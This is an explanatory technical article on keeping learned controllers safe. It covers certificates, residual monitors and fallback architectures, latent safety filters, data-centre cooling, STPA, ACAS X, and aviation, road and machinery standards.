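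The vehicle in the tube example halves its sideways deviation x at each step and is unsafe 1 m or more from the centre. Here, the pushes are random gusts with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1 m. With B = x², the average score after one step is 0.25x² + 0.01, so the score rises by at most 0.01 per step on average. A vehicle that starts at the centre therefore has at most a 20% chance of becoming unsafe within 20 steps.

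That limit is correct but far too high. If the gusts follow a normal distribution, engineers can use B = exp(25x² − 25) instead, which is also 1 at the boundary but much smaller near the centre. The same argument then gives a limit of about one in eight billion. The main difficulty is therefore finding a good function.

The lower limit also depends more on the model. If the real gusts have a standard deviation of 0.2 m, the vehicle becomes unsafe within 20 steps about once in 3,700 attempts. That rate is two million times the second certificate's limit, but well below the first certificate's limit of 20%.

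### Neural certificates

Engineers used to construct certificates by hand, often from physical ideas such as energy. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes how a neural network can replace the handwritten formula. A program trains the network on sampled states until it meets the certificate's conditions at those states. A solver, which reasons about formulas instead of testing examples, then searches for a state where the conditions fail. If it finds one, training continues with that state included. If it proves that none exists, the certificate is valid for the whole model, however the network was trained.

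Recent methods also prove that the system reaches its goal. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) trains one network as the controller and another as the certificate, for systems that change continuously under random noise. The certificate guarantees a probability of at least 1 − 1/M that the system reaches the goal without entering an unsafe state, where M sets how high the score must be in unsafe states. A 99% guarantee requires an M of 100. *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (2026) covers systems that move in discrete steps and lets the certificate change over time. This suits tasks with a deadline, because a drone far from its goal is less likely to reach it with two steps left than with fifty.

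The solver needs the system's equations, which limits the method's use on robots that steer by camera. Certifying such a robot would require either a formula for what the camera shows in every state or a proven limit on the error of the component that estimates the state from the images.

Abate presents certificates as a way to avoid the rapid growth in the number of regions, but checking a neural certificate can run into a similar problem. One simple check evaluates the network on a grid so fine that the network's output can't change much between neighbouring points. With 100 points per variable, this takes 10,000 evaluations for two variables and a trillion for the drone's six. A solver can rule out large areas at once, but the computation it needs also tends to increase steeply with the number of variables and the size of the network.

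## Detecting model error during operation and falling back

Certificates and failure probabilities that engineers calculate before deployment hold only if the model behind them is accurate. Once the controller is running, it can check the model against every new observation. A controller with such a monitor repeats five steps:

1. It predicts the next state from its present estimate and the action it is about to take.
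2. It carries out the action.
3. It observes the result.
4. It subtracts the prediction from the observation, which gives the residual.
5. It continues as before if the residuals are small, becomes more cautious if they grow, and hands over to a simpler controller if it can no longer rely on the model.

Residuals can reveal errors that the model's own uncertainty estimate misses. The five networks trained on dry roads made similar predictions for wet asphalt, but the residual after one second of braking would have been 2 m/s. However, a residual appears only after the model has been wrong, which may be too late to act.

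### Handing over while the fallback can still succeed

The Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s, is a common design for the handover. It has an advanced controller that performs well but is not fully verified, a simple baseline controller, and a decision module that switches between them. Engineers certify the baseline controller and the decision module in advance, so that bugs in the advanced controller cannot make the machine unsafe, as *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) explains. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares the design to a driving instructor's car, which has two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

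According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), the baseline controller only has to keep the system safe or bring it back to safety, so it doesn't have to do the same job as the advanced one. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which stops aircraft from flying into the ground. Its fallback is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls up.

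For the braking car, the fallback is full braking. The decision module should let the advanced controller act for another step of length Δt only if the car could still stop afterwards:

gap > vΔt + v²/(2μg)

At 20 m/s, with steps of 0.1 s and the true friction coefficient of 0.5, the limit is 42.8 m. The outcome depends on the gap that remains when full braking begins:

| Gap when full braking begins | Outcome on the real road |
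|---|---|
| 50 m | stops 9.2 m short of the obstacle |
| 40.8 m | stops just at the obstacle |
| 35 m | hits at 7.5 m/s |
| 29.1 m | hits at 10.7 m/s |

A monitor that waits for a residual may detect the friction error too late. If the advanced controller starts braking at 35 m, the residual after 0.2 s is 0.4 m/s, but by then the car has 31.1 m left and needs 36.9 m to stop, even at full braking.

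The car needs earlier evidence of the lower friction, which it could get from a hard stop at the previous junction or a short brake test while the road is clear. In 0.3 s of hard braking, the car would lose 1.5 m/s instead of the predicted 2.1 m/s. The decision module could then use the lower friction value and switch in time.

The hardest part of the design is the rule for switching to the fallback controller, according to *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*. Its method repeatedly computes the set of positions the vehicle could soon reach, and switches if this set touches an obstacle or the set another vehicle could reach. Larger sets give earlier warnings but also cause more unnecessary switches.

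Designers must also decide when to switch back from the baseline controller. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) note in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that the baseline controller in traditional Simplex keeps control permanently once it takes over. Their version can return control to a neural network and retrain it after it proposes a potentially unsafe action. The decision module in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) also switches back once the system is safe and stable. The condition for switching back should be stricter than the condition for switching to the baseline, or control may alternate between the two controllers many times a second.

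Some baseline controllers are too complex to verify in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that verification with checks during operation, so the baseline can be a neural network or use MPC. The paper proves that the architecture is safe. In a case study with groups of F-16 aircraft, the architecture prevented collisions even though the neural networks sometimes gave unsafe commands. Such checks have to predict what a command will do, so they also depend on a model.

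### Adjusting the error range during operation

A monitor needs a threshold for what counts as a large residual. Split conformal prediction uses calibration data to set a fixed threshold, which may no longer suit the conditions the controller meets. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) introduced a method that changes the threshold as errors come in.

The controller keeps a record of past errors. At step t it uses an error range that would have covered a share 1 − α(t) of them. After the next observation it updates α(t):

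α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t))

Here α is the target miss rate, γ is the step size, and err(t) is 1 if the error fell outside the range and 0 otherwise. A miss therefore widens the next range, and a success narrows it slightly.

Suppose α is 10%, γ is 0.05, and past errors in a car's predicted position are spread evenly between 0 and 20 cm. The car then reaches a slippery road. For simplicity, the record of past errors stays fixed:

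| Step | α(t) | Error range | Actual error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 18.0 cm | 12 cm | covered |
| 2 | 0.105 | 17.9 cm | 19 cm | miss |
| 3 | 0.060 | 18.8 cm | 24 cm | miss |
| 4 | 0.015 | 19.7 cm | 24 cm | miss |
| 5 | −0.030 | unlimited | 24 cm | covered |

When α(t) is negative, the method makes the range unlimited, and α(t) takes six steps to return to zero. No plan is safe against an unlimited error, so the controller would have to fall back or cap the range.

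Gibbs and Candès prove that over T steps the share of misses differs from α by at most

(max{α(1), 1 − α(1)} + γ) / (γT)

This holds for any sequence of data, even if the data are not exchangeable. In the example, the difference after 1,000 steps is at most 1.9 percentage points. With γ = 0.005, the value used in the paper's experiments, it could be as much as 18 points. A small step size also reacts slowly. With γ = 0.005 and a starting value of α(t) = 0.10, the range would become unlimited only after 23 misses in a row, which takes more than a second at 20 steps per second. A large step size reacts faster but makes the range swing between too narrow and too wide.

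*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this guarantee weaker than the usual one because it covers only the average over the whole stream of data. A range with unlimited width on nine steps out of ten and zero width on the tenth would also achieve 90% coverage. A 10% miss rate allows 7,200 misses in an hour of driving at 20 steps per second, and any of them could come just before a collision.

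### Safety filters inside a world model

A robot that works from camera images has no simple formula for its stopping distance. A latent safety filter instead learns a safety value V for each latent state z of a world model:

V(z) = min{l(z), max V(z′)}

The score l(z), also learned, is negative if the state is a failure. The maximum is over all actions, and z′ is the state the model predicts after each one. V is the lowest score the robot will reach if it acts as safely as possible from now on, so a negative V means failure is unavoidable. As *AnySafe* (2025) describes, the filter allows an action if V is positive and otherwise substitutes one from a fallback policy.

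V and the fallback policy are both trained by reinforcement learning on imagined rollouts, so errors in the world model affect both. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) warns that the fallback policy can exploit these errors during training and appear safer than it is, much as a planner's plans can appear better than they are.

A common remedy, used in the 2025 latent safety filter UNISafe, is to treat states as unsafe where an ensemble's predictions disagree. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea while a robot is still learning. Its filter receives a reward for each step that is both safe and well predicted, and a large penalty for leaving the region where both hold. The robot collects data under the filter's protection, the model improves, and the filter can then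 allow more. On a simulated cart with a pole and a simulated two-legged walker, the method reduced failures during training at least a hundredfold compared with established methods. But Eisele and colleagues note that safety carries over to the real system only as far as the model is accurate where the ensemble's predictions agree.

Filters can also block safe actions. If the encoder maps a safe and an unsafe state to the same latent state, the filter can't block the unsafe one without blocking the safe one too. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) compares three designs on a navigation task. The one with a separate encoder, trained only on safety labels, blocked the fewest safe actions and reached the most goals.

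### Confident ensembles and observed errors

The filter in *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) responds to residuals instead of disagreement. At each step, it measures the distance between the latent state the model predicted and the one the encoder infers from the new image. Adaptive conformal inference turns these distances into a radius. The filter then searches within that radius of the next predicted state for the lowest value of V and bases its decision on that value. When the model is accurate, the radius is small and the filter rarely interferes. A cap on the radius keeps the search from reaching latent states that correspond to nothing real. The radius starts at this cap because the filter has no observations yet.

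Their first test uses a simulated car among obstacles. They trained its world model on 1,500 runs, then added a "slippery" zone in which the car travels 1.5 times as fast as it did in training. Disagreement among the networks in UNISafe's ensemble barely changed when the car entered the zone, and stayed below the alarm threshold until the car crashed. A map of disagreement across positions and headings showed no noticeable difference between inside and outside the zone. The networks had all learned the normal speed, so they made the same wrong prediction.

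Another filter, ACoFi, failed as well. It also uses adaptive conformal inference, but applies it to inconsistencies in the learned safety values. Those values came from the same wrong model and remained consistent with each other, so ACoFi's score stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the zone. The latent residual immediately rose sharply, and the new filter steered the car away in time. This test illustrates how the methods fail but does not measure how often.

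For a quantitative test, Cao and Bansal used a simulated robot arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. They trained the model on 3,000 scripted attempts, of which 1,286 had failed. When the model had only its natural errors, the new filter had the fewest failures and a success rate comparable to the others. When they changed the time step or delayed the images, the new filter had the highest success rate, but UNISafe had the fewest failures. UNISafe often treated the situation as unfamiliar and stalled, so many attempts ended in neither success nor failure. The new filter also left more attempts unfinished than it had without these changes, partly because the task policy had never learned to resume after an intervention.

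A physical arm had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The researchers replayed recorded actions under four filters: their own, UNISafe, ACoFi, and LatentSafe, which does not adapt. They tested each filter in three conditions, with 20 replays of failed throws and 20 of successful ones per condition, for 480 runs in total.

| Condition | Failed throws that the filters rescued |
|---|---|
| Same conditions as in training | All four rescued a significant number |
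| Sudden, forceful throw | The new filter and UNISafe rescued many, LatentSafe and ACoFi few |
| Images delayed by 10 steps (about 0.7 s) | The best of the other three rescued half as many as the new filter |

Each rescue rate comes from only 20 replays. A filter that rescued 15 of 20, for example, could have a true rate from about 51% to 91%, so moderate differences may be due to chance. The replays also followed recorded actions whatever the filter did, so they could not show whether UNISafe would stall as it did in simulation. The new filter took about 40 milliseconds per step, roughly twice as long as the others but within the 67 milliseconds available.

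The paper's theorem concerns the error range, not accidents. With probability at least 1 − α_cal, the share of steps on which the error exceeds the range is at most

α + α_traj + (max{α, 1 − α} + λ)/(λT)

Here λ is the step size (γ above), and α_traj and α_cal are tolerances the researchers chose when they set the cap. On the physical arm, α was 20%, α_traj and α_cal were both 25%, and λ was 0.05. For a ten-second run of 150 steps, the theorem then implies a probability of at least 75% that the error exceeds the range on at most 56% of steps.

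The system can be unsafe even when the error stays within the range, because V itself may be wrong. Cao and Bansal say that their method is reactive and "does not provide formal safety guarantees". The theorem also assumes that new runs are exchangeable with the calibration runs, which may be false once the filter takes recovery actions that are not in the calibration data.

The residual cannot reflect anything the encoder leaves out. The encoder also uses the model's prediction to interpret a new image, so if it relies too heavily on that prediction, the two latent states could stay close together while the real scene differs from both.

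### Wider margins as errors grow

A controller can also respond to residuals without handing over. Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Residual-Conservative Model Predictive Path Integral Control*, do this for MPPI, the planner that averages randomly sampled plans. Their controller smooths the size of the residual, s, over time:

new average = 0.8 × old average + 0.2 × s

As the average grows, the planner treats obstacles as larger, raises the penalty for entering them and samples closer to its current plan. It also raises the temperature λ to rely less on cost differences that an inaccurate model may have got wrong.

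Suppose the residual jumps from 0 to 0.5 and stays there. The average is 0.10 after one step and 0.34 after five. With the settings from one of the paper's experiments, the controller treats an obstacle with a radius of 1.5 m as if its radius were 1.6 m after one step and 1.84 m after five. Five steps take half a second, in which a fast vehicle could cover most of the remaining distance to the obstacle.

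Yoon and Kim tested the method in simulation, with 50 trials per controller on each task:

| Task | Model error | Standard MPPI | Adaptive version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving point that must avoid an obstacle | Actuator responds with a lag of 0.9 s | 64% success | 94% success |
| Two-joint arm | Wrong masses, actuator lag, sensor noise | 56% success | 96% success |

The point took an average of 249 steps to reach its goal instead of 233, while the arm became faster as well as safer. But the comparison changes several things at once and includes no version with permanently larger margins, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from adapting to the residual.

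The theory assumes that the mismatch does not grow within the planning period, which is false for a car about to drive from asphalt onto ice. The paper also claims that its bound on the probability of a violation falls as the residual grows, but this claim needs a further condition. Although one factor in the bound falls, another rises if the planned clearance stays the same, because the prediction error uses up more of that clearance.

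### Cooling data centres

Google used several of these safeguards in data centre cooling years before latent safety filters existed. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the controller, which Google built with its AI company DeepMind. Every five minutes, neural networks predicted how possible actions would affect energy use and temperature. The controller discarded low-confidence actions, then chose the most efficient remaining action that met its safety limits. A separate system at the data centre checked that action against its own limits before carrying it out.

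If the AI controller broke a safety limit, it automatically handed control to the rules that ordinary cooling plants use. The handover was gradual, to avoid sudden changes. Operators could also take over at any time. Google had also restricted the AI to a narrow operating range, which reduced efficiency somewhat. Gamble and Gao report that energy savings rose from 12% to around 30% in nine months. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reports savings of around 40% for an earlier version that only made recommendations to staff.

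The best-documented successor controlled cooling plants at a university and at a building with shops and flats. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, used an ensemble of ten networks and discarded any action for which

predicted value + standard deviation > limit

If a water temperature must stay below 7.2 °C and the model predicts 7.0 °C, the controller accepts the action if the prediction's standard deviation is 0.1 °C and rejects it if the standard deviation is 0.3 °C. If no acceptable action was left, or if the controller broke a limit by more than the tolerated amount, the plant returned to its usual rules. In three-month trials, energy use fell by 9% at the university and 13% at the other site. Luo and colleagues state that the controller keeps future temperatures and flows within their limits only if the prediction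 model is correct.

The engineers also found an error that did not show up in the residuals, which were small. The usual rules had rarely varied their actions, so the network had learned to predict from the plant's state alone. Its predictions were accurate while those rules controlled the plant, but they could not be used to judge which action was better. They discovered this by changing one action at a time in the model and comparing the predicted effect with what they knew about the plant.

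There is less evidence of wider use. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) lists a system that the telecommunications company TELUS and the Vector Institute launched for TELUS sites in Canada. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the 2022 results come from two field experiments, not a lasting rollout. It also does not count Google's data-centre controller as reinforcement learning, because there is no public primary source for that claim, although Luo and colleagues describe the controller's algorithm as similar to their own. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) cautions that published savings are not always comparable and may not predict what another operator would save.

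Falling back is easier for a cooling plant than for a car in fast traffic, which has no equally safe default. The cooling controller acts only every five minutes, and the usual rules can run the plant indefinitely.

### False alarms

If a monitor checks a car 20 times a second and each check has a 1-in-10,000 chance of a false alarm, it will raise about seven false alarms an hour. Requiring three alarms in a row would almost eliminate them if they were independent, but one bump in the road can disturb several readings. This requirement would also delay a genuine response by 0.1 s, or 2 m at 20 m/s.

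False alarms can be dangerous, since a car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind. Suppressing them with a delay, like the one-second delay in Uber's test car, can also be dangerous because it postpones responses to real hazards. A graded response avoids some of this conflict. A small residual could make the car slow down slightly, which does little harm if the alarm is false, and only a large one would trigger full braking.

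### Errors that appear only with the harm

Some errors produce no residual until the accident. In the simulated slippery zone, the filter had time to detect the car's higher speed before the car reached an obstacle. If the zone had begun right beside the obstacle, the filter would have detected the error too late. A pedestrian hidden behind a van produces no residual until she steps out, and a friction error produces none while the car drives gently.

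Controllers can deal with some of these errors by looking for evidence in advance, as in the brake test. For the others, they need a safety margin already in place. A car that passes a parked van slowly can still stop if somebody appears, even if its model did not predict anyone there.

### Fallbacks that share the faulty model

A fallback is much less useful if it fails for the same reason as the main controller. If each fails in 1% of dangerous situations and the failures are independent, both fail in one dangerous situation in 10,000. If the same faulty model causes all the failures, both fail in one in 100.

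Latent safety filters are vulnerable to this. Residuals make Cao and Bansal's filter intervene earlier, but the fallback policy still learned what is safe from rollouts generated by the world model. A decision module that took its friction value from the main controller's model would step in too late, as with the safety filters for MPPI, even if engineers had carefully verified its code.

Engineers can reduce this dependence by giving the fallback its own sensors and a deliberately pessimistic model, such as one that fixes the friction coefficient at 0.5. In Tempe, the Volvo's own emergency braking could have served as a separate fallback. In Google's data centres, the local checks and backup rules did not depend on the neural networks, so they could still work when a network made a wrong prediction with high confidence.

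## What safety standards and regulators ask for

A manufacturer that gives its controller an independent fallback still has to convince others that the whole system is safe. It usually does so with a safety case, which is a written, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For conventional software, much of the evidence is code that a reviewer can trace line by line to a requirement, but a neural network has no lines that can be traced this way. If the controller's behaviour also varies between runs, one successful test does not show that the next will succeed.

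### Tracing unsafe actions to their causes

Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding hazards in a control loop, including hazards that arise when every component works as designed. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, describe its four steps:

1. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent, the hazards that could lead to them, and the boundary of the system they can influence.
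2. They draw the control loops, showing each controller, what it controls, its actions and its feedback.
3. They look for situations in which an action, or its absence, would lead to a hazard.
4. They trace each unsafe action to possible causes, such as missing feedback, a wrong process model or an unsuitable control algorithm, and turn these into safety requirements.

"Process model" is STPA's term for the internal model. An action can be unsafe because the controller takes it in the wrong situation, fails to take it, takes it too early or too late, continues it for too long, or stops it too soon.

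For the braking car, one unsafe action is to start full braking less than 40.8 m from the obstacle when the friction coefficient is 0.5. It has at least three possible causes:

| Part of the loop | Cause | Possible requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Control algorithm | The optimiser runs out of time and returns a gentler plan | Reserve enough computing time for ten passes |
| Process model | The model uses a friction coefficient of 0.7 | Assume 0.5 unless a recent hard stop showed better grip |
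| Feedback | The radar reading arrives 0.1 s late | Timestamp every reading and allow for its age |

The late reading and the unfinished plan vary from run to run, while the friction error repeats. STPA finds both kinds of problem because it looks for ways an action could become unsafe, regardless of how probable they are. Because it assigns no probabilities, it cannot show that a randomised policy is safe enough. If a policy draws a dangerous steering angle once in a million decisions, the analysis lists that angle as an unsafe action of the control algorithm, and engineers must estimate the risk separately.

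The list of hazards also depends on who makes it. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) points out that different analysts working from the same sources would plausibly draw different control loops and find different hazards. A completed STPA is therefore evidence of a careful search, but it doesn't prove that the analysts found every hazard.

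### A neural network flying in formation

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) analyses a hypothetical flight test in which a neural network trained by reinforcement learning would fly a wingman aircraft into formation with a piloted lead aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues describe the work as the first use of STPA on a neural-network controller with runtime assurance, here a safety filter on the network's commands.

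The filter would change the network's command as little as possible while keeping the two aircraft apart and inside the test area. A separate monitor would switch off the experimental controls if the aircraft left a restricted range of flight conditions. A safety pilot on board could take over at any time.

Each of these safeguards can also act unsafely. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a wingman that is still at the minimum permitted distance but closing too fast to avoid a collision. A filter that intervened only at that distance would act too late, so its limit must depend on closing speed as well as distance. The filter and the network could also fail together if both received the same wrong position for the lead aircraft. The analysis lists such common-cause scenarios.

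Tracing a fault to the process model is harder when one network combines estimation and control. Analysts may see that the network commanded a turn towards the lead aircraft at the wrong moment, but not whether the error was in its estimate of the lead's path or in its choice of manoeuvre. Rismani and colleagues applied STPA to three AI systems, including an automatic insulin controller, and likewise found that the method's concepts still apply but need adapting to opaque models.

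The analysis only has to cover the conditions of the planned test. The aircraft would fly only by day and in good visibility, with no other traffic nearby except a photo aircraft at a safe distance. The lead aircraft would follow a pre-planned manoeuvre and could be simulated in the first tests. An operational aircraft flying at night among other traffic would need a new analysis.

### Aviation: fixed networks in less critical functions

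Aviation standards set the required rigour for software by the worst effect its failure could have. A failure of level A software could contribute to a catastrophic accident, of level B to a hazardous condition, and of level C to a "major" one, such as a significant increase in the crew's workload.

SAE International and EUROCAE, two standards organisations, are jointly writing the first aviation standard for developing machine-learning systems, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. According to their committee's slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue covers only models that are trained offline by supervised learning and do not learn during operation, in functions no more critical than level C. The wingman's network would be out of scope because its developers would train it by reinforcement learning, which the committee plans to include in a second issue.

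The draft takes a performance-based approach. According to the slides, safety in machine learning is "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance", and a deployed model is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. These two statements are compatible if the requirement permits errors. For example, a runway detector with a permitted miss rate of 1% could count as correct software even though it sometimes misses a runway.

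EUROCAE's page for its working group WG-114 describes AI systems as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities". This is misleading for a fixed network, whose output varies only through small rounding differences. The difficulty with such a network is that nobody can deduce from its requirements where it will be wrong. Actual variation in output gets less attention. The slides treat supporting hardware such as graphics processors as a source of random failures, a category that does not obviously include a processor that works correctly but adds numbers in a different order.

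The committee is behind schedule. Its first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and in August 2025 it aimed to publish the standard in June 2026. EUROCAE now lists ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026, and expects a report on gaps in the standard's treatment of reinforcement learning in June 2027. Once published, the standard will be a recommended practice, so manufacturers will have to follow it or justify an alternative only where a regulator adopts it as a way of meeting binding rules.

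The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposal for such rules, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. It sets general requirements for AI that assists people or works with them. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* lists supervised and unsupervised learning as the techniques covered. EASA told the trade publication Halldale (*Navigating the Runway*) that "continuous or online learning during operations is not permitted in certified environments". Developers can update a model only by training it offline and introducing the update through a documented change process. EASA also expects operators to monitor performance in service.

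The proposal was not yet binding in September 2026. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that comments had closed in March, that EASA had yet to respond to them and that a second proposal would apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft concept paper, which is guidance, that also covers reinforcement learning and systems that may operate with no person present. EASA took comments on the draft until 12 August.

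In a paper for aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests that they ask whether the evidence covers abnormal and rare conditions, and how the operator will detect data drift and unexpected behaviour after deployment. Both questions apply directly to a controller's internal model. Monitoring residuals could help the operator detect such drift and behaviour.

### ACAS X: uncertainty built into a table

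The collision-avoidance system ACAS X was designed using a probabilistic model, but the logic installed on the aircraft is repeatable. MIT Lincoln Laboratory developed it for the US Federal Aviation Administration as a successor to TCAS II, which uses hand-written rules. For ACAS X, the designers modelled aircraft motion as a Markov decision process, with probabilities for each change in motion. They assigned penalties to collisions and to unnecessary advice, and a computer worked backwards from the moment of closest approach to find the advice with the lowest expected penalty in every situation. The results are stored in a table, which the onboard system uses to look up advice in flight.

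In a much smaller version of the calculation, a collision carries a penalty of 1 and each step of advice a penalty of 0.01. Two aircraft collide if they are at the same height when their paths cross. Without advice, the height difference has a 25% chance of rising by 100 ft, a 25% chance of falling by 100 ft and a 50% chance of staying the same. After the advice "climb", the aircraft has a 75% chance of gaining 100 ft on the other and a 25% chance of gaining nothing because the pilot reacts late.

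| Steps left | Height above the other aircraft | Expected cost without advice | Expected cost of "climb" | Stored advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 ft | 0.50 | 0.26 | climb |
| 1 | 100 ft | 0.25 | 0.01 | climb |
| 1 | 200 ft | 0 | 0.01 | none |
| 2 | 0 ft | 0.135 | 0.0825 | climb |
| 2 | 100 ft | 0.07 | 0.0125 | climb |
| 2 | 200 ft | 0.0025 | 0.01 | none |

The calculation for two steps uses the lowest costs for one step, with "descend" treated as the mirror image of "climb" when the aircraft is below. At 200 ft with two steps left, waiting has a lower cost because the system can still give advice later.

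The aircraft's own sensors add uncertainty in flight, which ACAS X handles by weighting several possible states. If the small system gives a 60% probability to 200 ft and 40% to 100 ft, with two steps left, giving no advice has an expected cost of 0.0295, compared with 0.011 for "climb". The system therefore tells the pilot to climb, even though 200 ft, the more likely height, would need no advice. This calculation uses probabilities but no random numbers, so the same sensor readings and stored history produce the same advice.

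A table that gives repeatable advice can still be based on an inaccurate model. Suppose the other aircraft climbs 100 ft per step, which the small model does not allow for. A pilot who is 200 ft above it with two steps left receives no advice. One step later the difference is 100 ft, and the system advises a climb. If the pilot reacts late, as happens a quarter of the time, the aircraft collide. The table lists the risk of collision from the starting position as zero, but the actual risk is 25%. The real tables avoid this mistake because they include both aircraft's vertical speeds, but they still depend on assumptions about how pilots and aircraft behave.

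In 2015, Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues checked a development version of ACAS X against conditions for safe advice that they had proved mathematically. They found cases where its advice conflicted with those conditions. Because the logic was a fixed table, the developers could look up and examine each case.

### Compressing the table into neural networks

ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for uncrewed aircraft, needs lookup tables too large for much existing aircraft hardware. Kyle Julian and colleagues therefore trained neural networks to approximate an early set of the tables, which cut the storage by a factor of about 1,000. In their simulations, the networks did better than the tables on both safety and efficiency.

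The networks became a standard test for software that proves properties of neural networks. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues used their program Reluplex to examine 45 of them. They proved several properties, for example that certain networks never give a particular kind of advice in a specified range of situations. They also found an input on which one network violated a property it should have had.

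Those proofs concern a single output, not the result of following a series of them. In 2022, Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran analysed the closed loop and found collisions, even though they assumed perfect sensors, aircraft that followed the advice instantly, and an intruder that flew straight. The finding applies to the early compressed prototype, not to the ACAS X tables that aircraft carry.

The favourable simulation results are consistent with the collisions, because a network can do better than a table on average in simulation and still fail in a few encounters that the simulations rarely or never include.

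### Road vehicles: safety without a fault

ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for cars, deals with malfunctions. The braking car has no malfunction, only a wrong friction value. Such cases fall under ISO 21448, published in 2022, which covers hazards from "functional insufficiencies". These include limits of a sensor or algorithm and specifications that omit a situation. Manufacturers have to look for situations that trigger such hazards, reduce the risk from known ones and argue that the risk from unknown ones is low enough.

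ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends this approach to AI in road vehicles. It covers safety requirements for AI components, the selection of training data, testing, and monitoring after release. A developer of the five-network braking model would have to consider whether the training data included wet roads.

UL 4600, whose third edition dates from 2023, sets out what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle should contain. It does not prescribe a particular design or test, so a manufacturer may use a randomised or learned controller if it can support its claims. The standard also calls for safety performance indicators, which link claims in the safety case to measurements in service. If a safety case assumes that no more than one pedestrian prediction in 1,000 is wrong by over a metre, and the fleet records five in 1,000, the manufacturer must revisit the argument even if no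 car has hit anyone. Under an accident-based approach, the manufacturer may discover a fault like those behind the robotaxi recalls only after a collision.

These documents are not laws, and they become binding only where a regulator, a contract or a company's own commitments require them. A court or investigator may still use them as a benchmark for good practice.

### Machinery: keeping learned behaviour within limits

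IEC 61508 is the base standard for industrial functional safety. Its 2010 edition does not recommend using AI to correct faults at the three highest of its four safety integrity levels. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, covers AI in more detail and sorts it into three classes. Existing safety standards can cover Class I, Class II needs additional methods to show that it has the required properties, and no known set of methods is sufficient for Class III. The report also distinguishes AI that makes safety decisions from AI that only helps engineers during development. A small neural network with a proven output range might therefore be easier to justify than a large one, and either would be easier to justify as a design tool than as an emergency stop controller.

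A technical report contains guidance but no requirements. ISO and IEC have been developing the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series to provide requirements for AI in functional safety. Like other technical specifications, it has no legal force by itself.

From 20 January 2027, the EU Machinery Regulation will require an independent body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". It is unclear whether this wording covers a network that the manufacturer trains in the factory and does not change afterwards.

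The regulation requires the control system of a machine with evolving behaviour and some autonomy to keep the machine within a defined task and movement space. People must be able to correct the machine at all times, and the machine must record data about its safety-related decisions. For a randomised controller, a useful record would include the random numbers it used.

These rules allow some learning in service but confine its effects, whereas EASA's proposal excludes such learning from certified systems. One reason for the difference is that an aircraft has to keep flying when something goes wrong, while many factory machines can stop safely, often behind a fence.

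### Can statistics replace proof or reviewable code?

The performance-based approach is controversial for severe hazards. Its supporters point out that no one can write complete rules for a task such as recognising a runway in a camera image. EASA acknowledges that a learned system's behaviour may be hard to describe fully with the detailed requirements used in conventional development. According to slides from SAE International and EUROCAE, people also cannot directly understand a complex model's design or trace it to the functions it must perform. Supporters therefore argue that reviewing the network's millions of parameters would achieve little and that measured performance is more relevant evidence.

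In comments to Halldale, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, rejected "black boxes", systems whose processing nobody can understand or follow, as unsuitable for safety-critical uses. It said AI should meet the same standards as other aircraft systems. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* says developers must establish a model's limits as well as its accuracy, because rare weather, equipment failures and incomplete sensor data may all affect it.

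Testing alone is an impractical way to show that a controller meets the strictest aviation safety targets. Aviation guidance generally accepts catastrophic failures only if they occur less than once in a billion flight hours, and major failures only if they occur less than once in 100,000. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a system meets these limits takes about three billion failure-free hours for catastrophic failures and 300,000 for major ones. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would need 1,000 years to reach the first total and about five weeks to reach the second. Hobbs and colleagues cite a higher estimate, that testing an autonomous controller by traditional methods might take hundreds of billions of hours.

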